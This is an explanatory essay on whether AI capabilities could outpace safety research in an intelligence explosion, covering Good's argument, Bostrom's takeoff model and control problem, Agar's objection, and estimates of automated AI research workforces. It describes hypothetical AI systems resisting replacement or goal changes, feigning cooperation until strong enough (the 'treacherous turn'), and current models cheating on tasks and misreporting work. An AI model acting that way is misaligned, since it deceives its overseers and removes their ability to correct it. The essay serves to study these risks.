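# Why AI capabilities may outpace AI safety research in an intelligence explosion

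## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI itself. AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at this work, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. This is roughly the definition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts such an explosion with the fast but fairly steady progress of the last few years. No intelligence explosion has happened yet. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include university researchers and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, think one is possible and call the evidence preliminary.

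Some economists use a stricter definition, reserving the term for the case where AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*), which physics presumably rules out. The looser sense is enough to raise a safety concern, since ten years of progress in one year would be hard to cope with even if capabilities stayed finite.

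### Good's argument

The name comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959, but the version that people quote came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). As numbered premises it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
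2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The machines it designs could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So an intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

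Good left step 4 mostly unstated, and Chalmers (2010) supplied it in *The Singularity*. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines people can design. It can design a better machine than any of those, so it can design one better than itself. The next machine can do the same. This holds only if each machine actually does what it is able to do, and Chalmers lists disaster, a lack of inclination, and deliberate prevention as possible obstacles.

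Step 5 is the weak one, because the premises don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is then better than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. There would be no explosion in that case, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow.

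People who quote Good often leave out the proviso in step 6. Chalmers's quotation ends just before it, while the neuroscientist Christof Koch included it in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* in Scientific American. Good's abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The proviso still matters, because people must already have some control over a machine that will honestly explain how to control it. Somebody therefore has to do part of the safety work before the machine arrives.

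Good's definition also covers more intellectual activities than his argument needs, since the later steps rely only on the ability to design machines. The argument would work equally well for a system that was far better than any engineer at building AI but hopeless at law or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues model this case, in which AI improves quickly at the narrow skills used in AI research while its broader usefulness to the economy lags behind.

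### How companies build an AI system today

I. J. Good imagined one machine designing the next. In 2026, AI systems are instead developed by companies with a few thousand staff, a very large number of chips and, lately, AI systems working alongside the staff. Each company's main product is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. The most capable systems at any given time are called frontier models.

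Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a better way of filtering its training text. Engineers turn an idea into code and try it on small models first, where a failure wastes little computing power. They extrapolate from a series of small runs to predict what will happen at full size. The ideas that still look good go into one large training run, which can take three months or more. During this run, the network practises predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing.

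After its initial training, a model knows a great deal but is awkward to use. A further round of training teaches it to follow instructions. The model also attempts math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The company then tests what the model can do and whether it does what people ask, and usually returns to an earlier step based on the results.

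Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

The process uses compute (computing power), data and research labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape any released product. A newer use of compute is running AI systems that do research work. There are no public figures for its share of the total, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

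The data used to be mostly text from the internet, plus demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, which is one reason companies now rely on models' own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of training a model. Labour is also the input that AI can most directly replace, and Good's argument, applied to a modern company, is about what happens when it does.

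### Software progress and effective compute

A company can get a better model by using more chips or by using the same chips better. The second is called software progress, and it comes from better algorithms, data, code and training methods. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the compute used in training by the efficiency gained from software progress.

Suppose a company trains a model this year on 1,000 chips for three months. Next year it trains another for three months on 4,000 of the same chips, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given level of ability with a third of the computing. Effective compute has grown 12-fold, by a factor of 4 from hardware and 3 from software. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with this year's methods on 12,000 chips for three months. If the company had bought no new chips, effective compute would still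 have tripled.

Those numbers are close to real ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. Most of the estimates they collect for software progress range from 3 to 10 times a year, depending on how much of the process each estimate covers. They also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

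The multiplication is a simplification, because some software gains appear only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which helps a lot when training compute is high but little when it is low. Some apparent software progress may therefore depend on the growing supply of chips, and it might slow down at a company that stopped adding chips.

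Software matters most for the speed of an explosion. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, whereas an AI system that finds a better training method can contribute to its successor almost at once. For this reason, Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software advances alone.

### Three things that people call self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI improving AI, but people mean very different things by it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed public uses of the term. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute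 (AISI) uses the term in much the same way. This last sense is the most useful because the other two can be described more plainly as AI that helps with AI research and progress that accelerates by itself.

AI already helps with AI research. By May 2026, Anthropic's own AI system, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase. An OpenAI employee told Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, that the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people directed. At both companies, people still decide what is worth doing. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take AI's growing part in the research as evidence that full automation is on the way. They may be right, but that conclusion needs a separate argument, because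 AI could write most of the code without ever learning to pick the right problem. A company could stay for years at the stage where AI does nearly everything except choose what to work on.

Progress can slow down even in a laboratory that meets the strictest definition of recursive self-improvement, with AI systems doing all the research. Suppose such a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, and its AI systems double the efficiency of their own software in the first six months, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, and the next doubling takes three times as much research as the first, so the doubled workforce needs nine months to achieve it. If the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, the doubling after that takes thirteen and a half months.

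The result reverses if the second doubling takes only one and a half times as much research as the first. The enlarged workforce then finishes it in four and a half months, and the next doubling comes sooner still. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. It depends on whether each gain in AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. They criticise Good's "unquestionably" because full automation alone does not determine whether this happens.

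Full automation is not strictly necessary. The definition only requires that the human workforce not grow, so a laboratory with a constant human staff could meet it if AI made that staff productive enough. Self-sustaining acceleration can also be too gradual to be called an explosion, as it would be if a laboratory's pace of progress rose by a tenth over five years.

### Capabilities research and safety research

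For the question of control, it helps to divide AI research into capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. A training method that halves the cost of a model is a clear example. Safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, detecting when they do not, and limiting the harm. It includes, for example, techniques for catching a model that misreports its own work to its supervisors. The part of safety research that deals with a system's goals is called alignment.

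Plenty of work advances both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, because it is more likely to do what its user meant, and also turns a text predictor that is hard to use into something people will pay for. Anthropic describes the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A good answer would help people check systems smarter than they are, and would also help companies train such systems on tasks that no human can grade. Chan and colleagues note that today's models sometimes disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, and a company has commercial reasons to fix that, whatever it thinks about long-term risk.

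Capabilities research and safety research overlap but remain distinct, and AI systems may not speed up both by the same amount. The difference can determine whether a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguard against it. Suppose that at today's pace the capability is six years away and the safeguard is five, so the safeguard would arrive a year earlier. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and safety research four times faster, the capability would arrive in a little over seven months and the safeguard in fifteen, about eight months after the capability.

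AISI warns that faster AI progress could outrun people's ability to assess risks and to develop and test safety measures. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could also accelerate safety research. The question is whether capabilities or safety research would speed up more if AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

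## What was Bostrom's worry?

The best-known version of this worry comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many fields, and he called the problem of controlling what it does the "control problem". He argued that people must solve this problem before they build the first superintelligence, and that they may have very little time to do so once machines reach human level. He did not claim that superintelligence was close, and he wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

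### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Good's argument left open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. Bostrom approaches the question of speed through one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, weighted by its skill. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a company doubles its skilled effort while the next improvement becomes twice as hard to find, progress continues at the same speed. The equation is only qualitative, because it has no units for intelligence, effort or difficulty.

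Recalcitrance often rises because people tend to make the easy improvements first, but Bostrom gives several reasons why it might be low around human level. A project with working human-level software could run many more copies of it on computers that already exist. Bostrom calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang. The system might also learn very quickly. He imagines one that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Or progress might depend on one missing idea, and finding it could take a machine from well below human level to well above it.

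The reading example fits current AI poorly. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models do use up most of the easy reading in training, long before they can do a researcher's job. The hardware overhang is also less certain than it sounds, because frontier companies already use very large numbers of chips. Bostrom noted that the first human-level system might come from a project too expensive to scale up cheaply. The case for a fast transition therefore depends mostly on optimization power.

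### The crossover

Bostrom divides optimization power into the effort contributed by the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first, nearly all of it comes from people. The crossover is the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than the project and the world combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability also increases the effort going into the next improvement. A company whose AI writes most of its code has not necessarily reached the crossover, since writing code is only part of the effort.

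Bostrom works through two cases. In one, recalcitrance stays fixed at some value k, and the system supplies all the effort, which equals its intelligence, I. The equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, and its solution is exponential growth, I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting intelligence. The doubling time is constant at about 0.69k, so if k is ten months, the system's intelligence doubles about every seven months.

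The other case has falling recalcitrance. Suppose that before the system can help, people supply a constant effort c and its ability doubles every 18 months, which is roughly what better chips and software had achieved historically. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if each doubling makes the system half as hard to improve, so recalcitrance must be 1/I and the equation is dI/dt = cI. Now add the system's own effort, I, to the human effort. The equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I, and the crossover comes when I equals c. Solving it from there gives these times:

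| Ability compared with the crossover | Months needed with the system's help | Months needed with human effort alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 | 18 |
| 4 times | 12.2 | 36 |
| 8 times | 14.9 | 54 |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 | 179 |

The formula gives infinite ability at 18 months. Bostrom does not expect that to happen, because the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system approached physical limits, if not earlier. The more useful result is that the thousandfold gain takes a year and a half instead of fifteen years.

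This case depends heavily on the assumption that human effort was constant during the historical doublings. In fact, spending on chips and software and the number of people working on them grew a great deal. If effort had doubled each time ability doubled, recalcitrance would not have fallen at all, and the same calculation would give ordinary exponential growth after the crossover. Toby Ord adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can head for infinity in finite time only if the time each pass through the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A loop that includes a three-month training run doesn't meet that condition unless the runs keep getting much shorter.

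Bostrom uses both cases as illustrations and concludes only that feedback after the crossover tends strongly to make the transition faster than it would otherwise be. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how fast the transition would be. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that Bostrom never estimates where the crossover lies, and that many projects attract more effort without ever rivaling the rest of the world. Economists have since tried to measure these quantities with growth models.

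### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to strong superintelligence a takeoff. Strong superintelligence means far more intellectual ability than all of present humanity combined. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last, because that determines what people can do.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. In that time, governments could negotiate treaties and set up ways to enforce them, universities could train new experts, and researchers could try one approach after another. Better solutions would appear along the way and make most earlier preparations obsolete.

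A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could respond, but would have little time to analyse the situation or test different approaches. They could use existing institutions and security systems, but would not have time to develop and deploy new ones. Small groups might gain disproportionate influence in the confusion.

A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and people might not notice it until it was over. The outcome would depend almost entirely on what they had prepared beforehand. At the slower end of this range, people might manage a simple action, which Bostrom compares to opening the suitcase that holds nuclear launch codes.

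Bostrom thought that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. An explosion that compresses years of progress into months would most naturally produce a moderate takeoff, so his worry doesn't depend on a machine transforming itself overnight.

Even a moderate takeoff could leave a single project in charge. Suppose it takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and could shut the rival down in that time.

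### Why control has to come first

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help with their nests. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an owl egg is hard enough and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find it very difficult to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on.

Bostrom's argument for taking the problems in the cautious sparrow's order runs roughly as follows:

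1. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with people's would have reason to stop them from replacing it or changing its goals, and it would be able to.
2. So if control of the first superintelligence fails, people don't get a second attempt.
3. Good behaviour in a weaker system is poor evidence of good goals. A system with bad goals that understood its position would cooperate until it was strong enough not to need to. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the treacherous turn.
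4. A moderate or fast takeoff leaves little time between the first human-level system and the first superintelligence.
5. So people need to solve the control problem, or come close, before the takeoff starts.

The argument depends on step 3 more than readers might expect, because people get many attempts at weaker systems even though they get only one at the first superintelligence. If lessons from weaker systems carried over reliably, people could still learn by trial and error, and step 2 would matter much less.

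Step 4 determines how early the work has to begin. Bostrom expects people to find and test better solutions during a slow takeoff, so someone who accepts the other steps but expects a takeoff lasting fifty years has much less reason to hurry.

After the crossover, the system's effort goes into making itself more capable. Control work falls behind if people still do it at human speed, and they can safely hand it to the system only if they already trust the system to some degree. This argument does not assume that safety research is unusually hard for AI, which is a separate reason to expect it to lag.

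### Changing the order of arrival

In chapter 14, Bostrom asks what people could do about this. He doubts that refusing to develop a technology prevents it permanently. As long as research continues somewhere, he expects people to eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. But they may still be able to influence which technologies come first. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up those that protect against them. For AI, this means judging a policy mainly by how much work on controlling AI would be finished under it when superintelligence arrives.

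Faster computer chips do badly by this standard for three reasons. They bring superintelligence closer, which leaves less time for control work. They make it easier to succeed by brute force, trying huge numbers of possibilities without understanding why the successful ones work, and the resulting systems may be harder to control than carefully designed ones. They also make a fast takeoff more likely, because a project that found the right software could scale up immediately on abundant hardware. The point about brute force has held up well. Today's frontier models come from enormous training runs, and their developers understand only a little of what goes on inside them.

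The effect of better human thinking is less obvious. If drugs or genetic selection made researchers cleverer, the researchers would build AI sooner but also make more progress on the control problem. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away and a solution to the control problem is 25 years away. If cleverer researchers do everything twice as fast, superintelligence arrives after 10 years and the solution after 12 and a half, which is still too late. But if they work twice as fast on AI and three times as fast on control, the solution arrives first, after a little over eight years.

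Bostrom thinks greater cleverness might well help control research more than AI development, because control research depends more on reasoning and less on accumulated experience. AI developers can try things and keep whatever works, whereas people working on control have to foresee a problem they have never met and solve it without the usual feedback. This argument was stronger in 2014, when there were hardly any systems to test control methods on. Many safety researchers now run experiments on real models, and those experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is.

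### Openness and the leader's margin

Bostrom later applied the same reasoning to whether AI developers should publish their work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he uses "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected safety researchers to share most of their results anyway, so more openness across the field would speed up other AI research more than safety research. He considered this effect fairly weak, because openness would probably change the overall speed of AI research only modestly.

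Bostrom was more concerned about competition. Suppose a control method needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead falls behind halfway through, possibly to a rival that skips the work. A method that makes the AI less useful creates the same problem. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead.

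Openness shortens the leading developer's lead, because everyone can copy its methods. In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom guessed that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers published little and a few months ahead if they published a lot. With complete openness, the lead would disappear.

Bostrom supported some kinds of openness. He thought that developers should share safety techniques, and that publishing other research early might do little harm, since the information would spread anyway before the final stage. He also thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capabilities. Developers get plenty of feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and an outsider may notice when they do.

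### Agar's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty of the control problem. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepts that nobody has solved it, but argues that it is reasonable to proceed on the assumption that somebody will. He compares solving it to building a better car battery. The best electric car of 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could yet build a battery that lasted 600, engineers knew roughly how to get there, because they only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing. Agar contrasts this with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, a problem that no existing line of research looks likely to solve.

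Agar groups control with batteries because he expects AI systems to become competent agents gradually. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could not have planned a trip to a city. A clumsy agent with bad goals would reveal them. Agar imagines a cancer-research system that decides to cause cancer and starts advising people to use more tobacco and sunbeds. Its programmers would notice and rewrite it. Developers would get many chances to make such corrections before any system became skilled enough to be dangerous. Because the solution comes from progress in AI, delaying AI would also delay the solution.

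Agar also points out that Bostrom's scenarios support the claim that a hostile superintelligence would be very hard to stop, but give much less support to the claim that AI research is likely to produce one.

Agar's expectation of gradual progress has held up so far. Today's models are far more capable than Watson, and developers still find bad behaviour in them and train it away. His battery comparison is weaker, because an engineer can measure a battery's range by driving the car until it stops. Nobody can test control of a superintelligence that directly, particularly if a capable system with bad goals would behave well during the test. Developers catch Agar's cancer system because it is clumsy, so they learn little from it about how a less clumsy system would behave.

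We can also reasonably expect somebody to solve a problem without knowing when they will. A driver in 2015 could be confident that batteries with a 600-kilometre range were coming and still run out of charge on a 600-kilometre trip. The timing matters to Bostrom because the problem has to be solved before superintelligence arrives.

An intelligence explosion would also leave developers fewer chances to make the corrections that Agar relies on. Suppose they need six months to find and fix the faults in each generation of AI. They could correct all ten generations if these arrived over ten years, but only two if all ten arrived within one year. Agar's objection is therefore persuasive for a slow takeoff, in which Bostrom also expected people to learn as they went, but much less persuasive for the fast takeoff he was worried about.

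Agar adds that a community of AI systems would restrain its hostile members, as human communities do. Bostrom answers a similar suggestion in the 2017 paper by arguing that systems built from the same template might all share the same flaw, and that a balance of power among AIs need not favour people. He notes that modern humans also competed with one another, which did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them.

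### What Bostrom has written since

A decade later, Bostrom moved somewhat closer to Agar's view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He points out that everyone alive today will eventually die without superintelligence, which might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

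In a second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but about 2.5% of them die each year. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best choice is to wait about two and a half years and launch with a risk of a little over 3%. If it instead falls by only a hundredth of itself each year, from 20% to 19.8% in the first year, the best choice is to launch at once.

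These results count only the interests of people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and someone who gives weight to them could favour a much longer wait. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

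In the paper, Bostrom also now expects safety work to be most productive after developers have a system capable of general human-level work but before they release it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" in this period because researchers could study the actual system and use its abilities to help them. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for perhaps another year, with diminishing returns after that. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards such a system and then be prepared to pause briefly before full deployment.

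Bostrom does not endorse any particular policy for bringing about a pause. A pause might come too early, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. It might also allow better chips and algorithms to accumulate, making progress more explosive when it resumed. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to voluntarily use some of its lead to take extra precautions.

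Bostrom's view has changed less than his new emphasis suggests. *Superintelligence* already had a section arguing that speed is better for people now alive, and the 2017 paper considered control work that can begin only when the AI is nearly finished. He still wants the risk reduced before full deployment. But he now expects some of the most valuable safety work to happen late, when researchers can study the real system, an opportunity the sparrows in his fable lacked.

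That plan works only if people can interrupt the takeoff. The fast takeoff Bostrom described in 2014 would leave no time to pause between the first human-level system and a superintelligence. A slower one would leave time, but only for a developer far enough ahead of its competitors to stop, and Bostrom estimates that the leading company is now a few months ahead.

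## How would AI speed up AI research?

Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff depends on a large supply of skilled effort that grows as AI improves, but his equation doesn't specify where that effort would come from. In the version of the argument that people mostly discuss now, it comes from AI systems doing the jobs of an AI company's research staff:

1. AI systems become able to do AI research at expert level, and they reach that point before they can do most other skilled work.
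2. A company with one such system can run millions of copies of it, at high speed and around the clock.
3. The copies improve AI software faster than the human staff did.
4. The better software makes the next copies more numerous, more capable or both, on the same chips.

Step 4 leads back to step 2. Each pass through this loop could be faster or slower than the last, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Even one pass would matter a great deal if the numbers in step 2 are right.

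### Why AI might automate AI research early

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI will eventually automate AI research. He assumes that advances in AI will let people gradually automate every human task. Whatever people still do in AI research is a human task, so AI will automate that too. This argument is valid, but AI research could still be the last job automated, so Step 1 needs reasons to expect its automation early.

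AI could automate AI research partly because the work happens on computers, whereas a biologist testing an idea has to wait for cells to grow. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*, that this could happen while robotics is still a long way off.

AI research also has many clear measures of success. Anthropic, for example, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A computer can grade the answer by timing it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. This suggests that AI will automate AI research unevenly, with making code faster coming before deciding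 which line of research deserves the next two years, because nobody can score that decision until the two years are over.

Chan and colleagues add that AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's, and more expertise in it. To automate tax law, a company would have to hire tax lawyers to judge the AI's answers, whereas it already employs people who can judge answers about AI research.

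AI companies have the most to gain from automating AI research. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company steers its research towards this goal because it sees it as the only way to stay at the frontier. He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics if it tried, but it gives that a lower priority. He also writes that greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, may not be the right thing for researchers to do collectively. The competitive pressure must be strong if OpenAI is going ahead despite its chief scientist's doubt.

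Aschenbrenner makes the bolder claim that AI research is fairly easy as research goes. He notes that some of the biggest advances of the last decade were very simple. One was to add a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). Another came largely from fixing a mistake in how earlier researchers set up their experiments. I find this less convincing than the other reasons, or at least the examples don't establish it.

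A useful change can be one line of code and still be very hard to find among the thousands of one-line changes that achieve nothing.

### What copying makes possible

Each human researcher takes more than twenty years to produce, but a company has to train an AI researcher only once. Aschenbrenner observes that hiring and training 100 million new people would be hopeless, but a company could teach one AI system how its projects work and then copy it. The copies could also share what they learn, so they needn't repeat one another's mistakes.

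AI systems can also work longer hours than human researchers. A week has 168 hours, so a system that runs continuously works 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week.

A company can make its AI models think faster by running fewer copies and giving each one more computing power. Aschenbrenner estimates that a company able to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers could instead run about a million copies at 100 times human speed. Each would do a year's thinking in under four days. Better software also raises speed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released about a year after OpenAI's original GPT-4, ran about ten times faster with similar scores on reasoning tests.

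### How many automated researchers could one company run?

Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, which are a little shorter than words on average. Chan and colleagues use tokens to estimate the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10^5 (500,000) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count this as one researcher's working day. So:

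10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5) tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

One estimate is about 20 million tokens per researcher-day, though the true number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first used OpenAI's computing capacity for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which was enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second counted ChatGPT's roughly four billion daily messages and added an allowance for other uses, which gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion, then converted tokens into workers in two ways. One assumed that a token from a model is equivalent to a token of human thought,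 and that people think at 380 words a minute. The other used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length.

| Estimate | Tokens a day | Tokens per working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, from human thinking speed | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

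Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' estimate, but both calculations use the same method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

The figure of 20 million generously assumes that the company would use all of its capacity for running models on research, though customers currently use much of it. If a tenth went to research, the workforce would be 2 million. The figure also assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing as today's systems do. If it needed 100 times as much for a day's work, 20 million would become 200,000. Both corrections together reduce the figure a thousandfold, to 20,000, but automated researchers would still outnumber a frontier company's human researchers several times over.

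A more basic problem is that the 500,000 tokens are what models produced in up to eight hours, whether or not the result was as good as an expert's. Epoch AI states that its count of AI workers applies only to tasks AI can already do. The calculation gives the size of the AI workforce once AI reaches expert level, but is no evidence about when that will happen.

### Why a million researchers are not a million times one

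A company with 10,000 times as many researchers would not make progress 10,000 times as fast. Many of them would have the same idea and test it separately. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to do this, since they had the same training. The researchers would also have to share the company's chips for their experiments.

Some work has to happen in order. Suppose solving a problem takes thirty experiments, each based on the results of the one before. A larger team can plan each experiment better, but it can't start the thirtieth until the twenty-ninth has finished. Faster thinking helps a little by shortening the gaps between experiments.

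Chan and colleagues suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. This could make an intelligence explosion either less or more likely. Millions of mediocre AI systems might achieve little, but a modest improvement in the underlying system would improve every copy at once, and could be worth more than another few million copies.

Aschenbrenner allows for all this by assuming that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, which he considers conservative. If the same relationship holds at every scale, each tenfold increase in researchers raises the pace by about 47%. A company that went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, a 10,000-fold increase, would then progress about 4.6 times as fast, fitting more than four years of progress into one.

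Nobody knows whether the true figure is higher or lower. Economists have tested their models of research on workforces that grew by a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that the models may not hold for such a huge increase. Instead, they imagine AI research with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers who work a tenth as fast, and argue that progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers or speeding them up. A restaurant with ten cooks would be in serious trouble if it lost nine, but it would gain little from hiring ninety more because the kitchen would be too crowded.

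### The software loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the loop when only software improves and the number and quality of chips stay fixed. Software here also includes the programs that let a model use tools or work with other models.

Software improvements can enlarge the AI workforce, by letting each copy run on less computing, or make each copy more capable. If researchers find a way to train a model with half the computing, the company can use the same chips to train a better one. Other improvements make a model more useful without making it more capable or reducing the computing it needs, as when OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training it to hold a helpful conversation.

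The AI workforce could grow very quickly even at the current rate of improvement. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Better chips account for some of that decline, but if software accounted for all of it, the number of copies of an AI that a company could run would grow a hundredfold in about two years at the slow end and about eight months at the fast end. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

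80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical company that starts with 10 million digital workers and can run three times as many on the same chips after each year of normal progress. If automation compresses three years of progress into one, the company ends that year with 270 million workers, all smarter than the ones it started with.

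Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so this kind of feedback is not new. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work it could do. A faster chip speeds up an engineer's simulations but not the rest of the job, whereas better AI could speed up a growing share of AI research, and eventually all of it.

### The slower loops through chips

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. AI systems already help engineers design chips, and Pachocki expects them to improve computing hardware as part of automated research. 80,000 Hours also describes a financial loop in which more chips let a company run more AI workers, who earn revenue that the company spends on more chips. Frontier companies' computing power has been growing three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue four- to fivefold.

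Both of these loops are slower because they depend on factories. A company can use a software improvement on every chip it already owns, but a better chip design only helps once new chips are made. Speeding up the factories would probably take capable robots, which are harder to build than software that writes software.

People expect the software loop to come first because it could play out in months, compared with five to twenty years for the loops that run through chips and robots. It is less certain, however, that the software loop would keep accelerating. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the chip loop stronger, since twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI.

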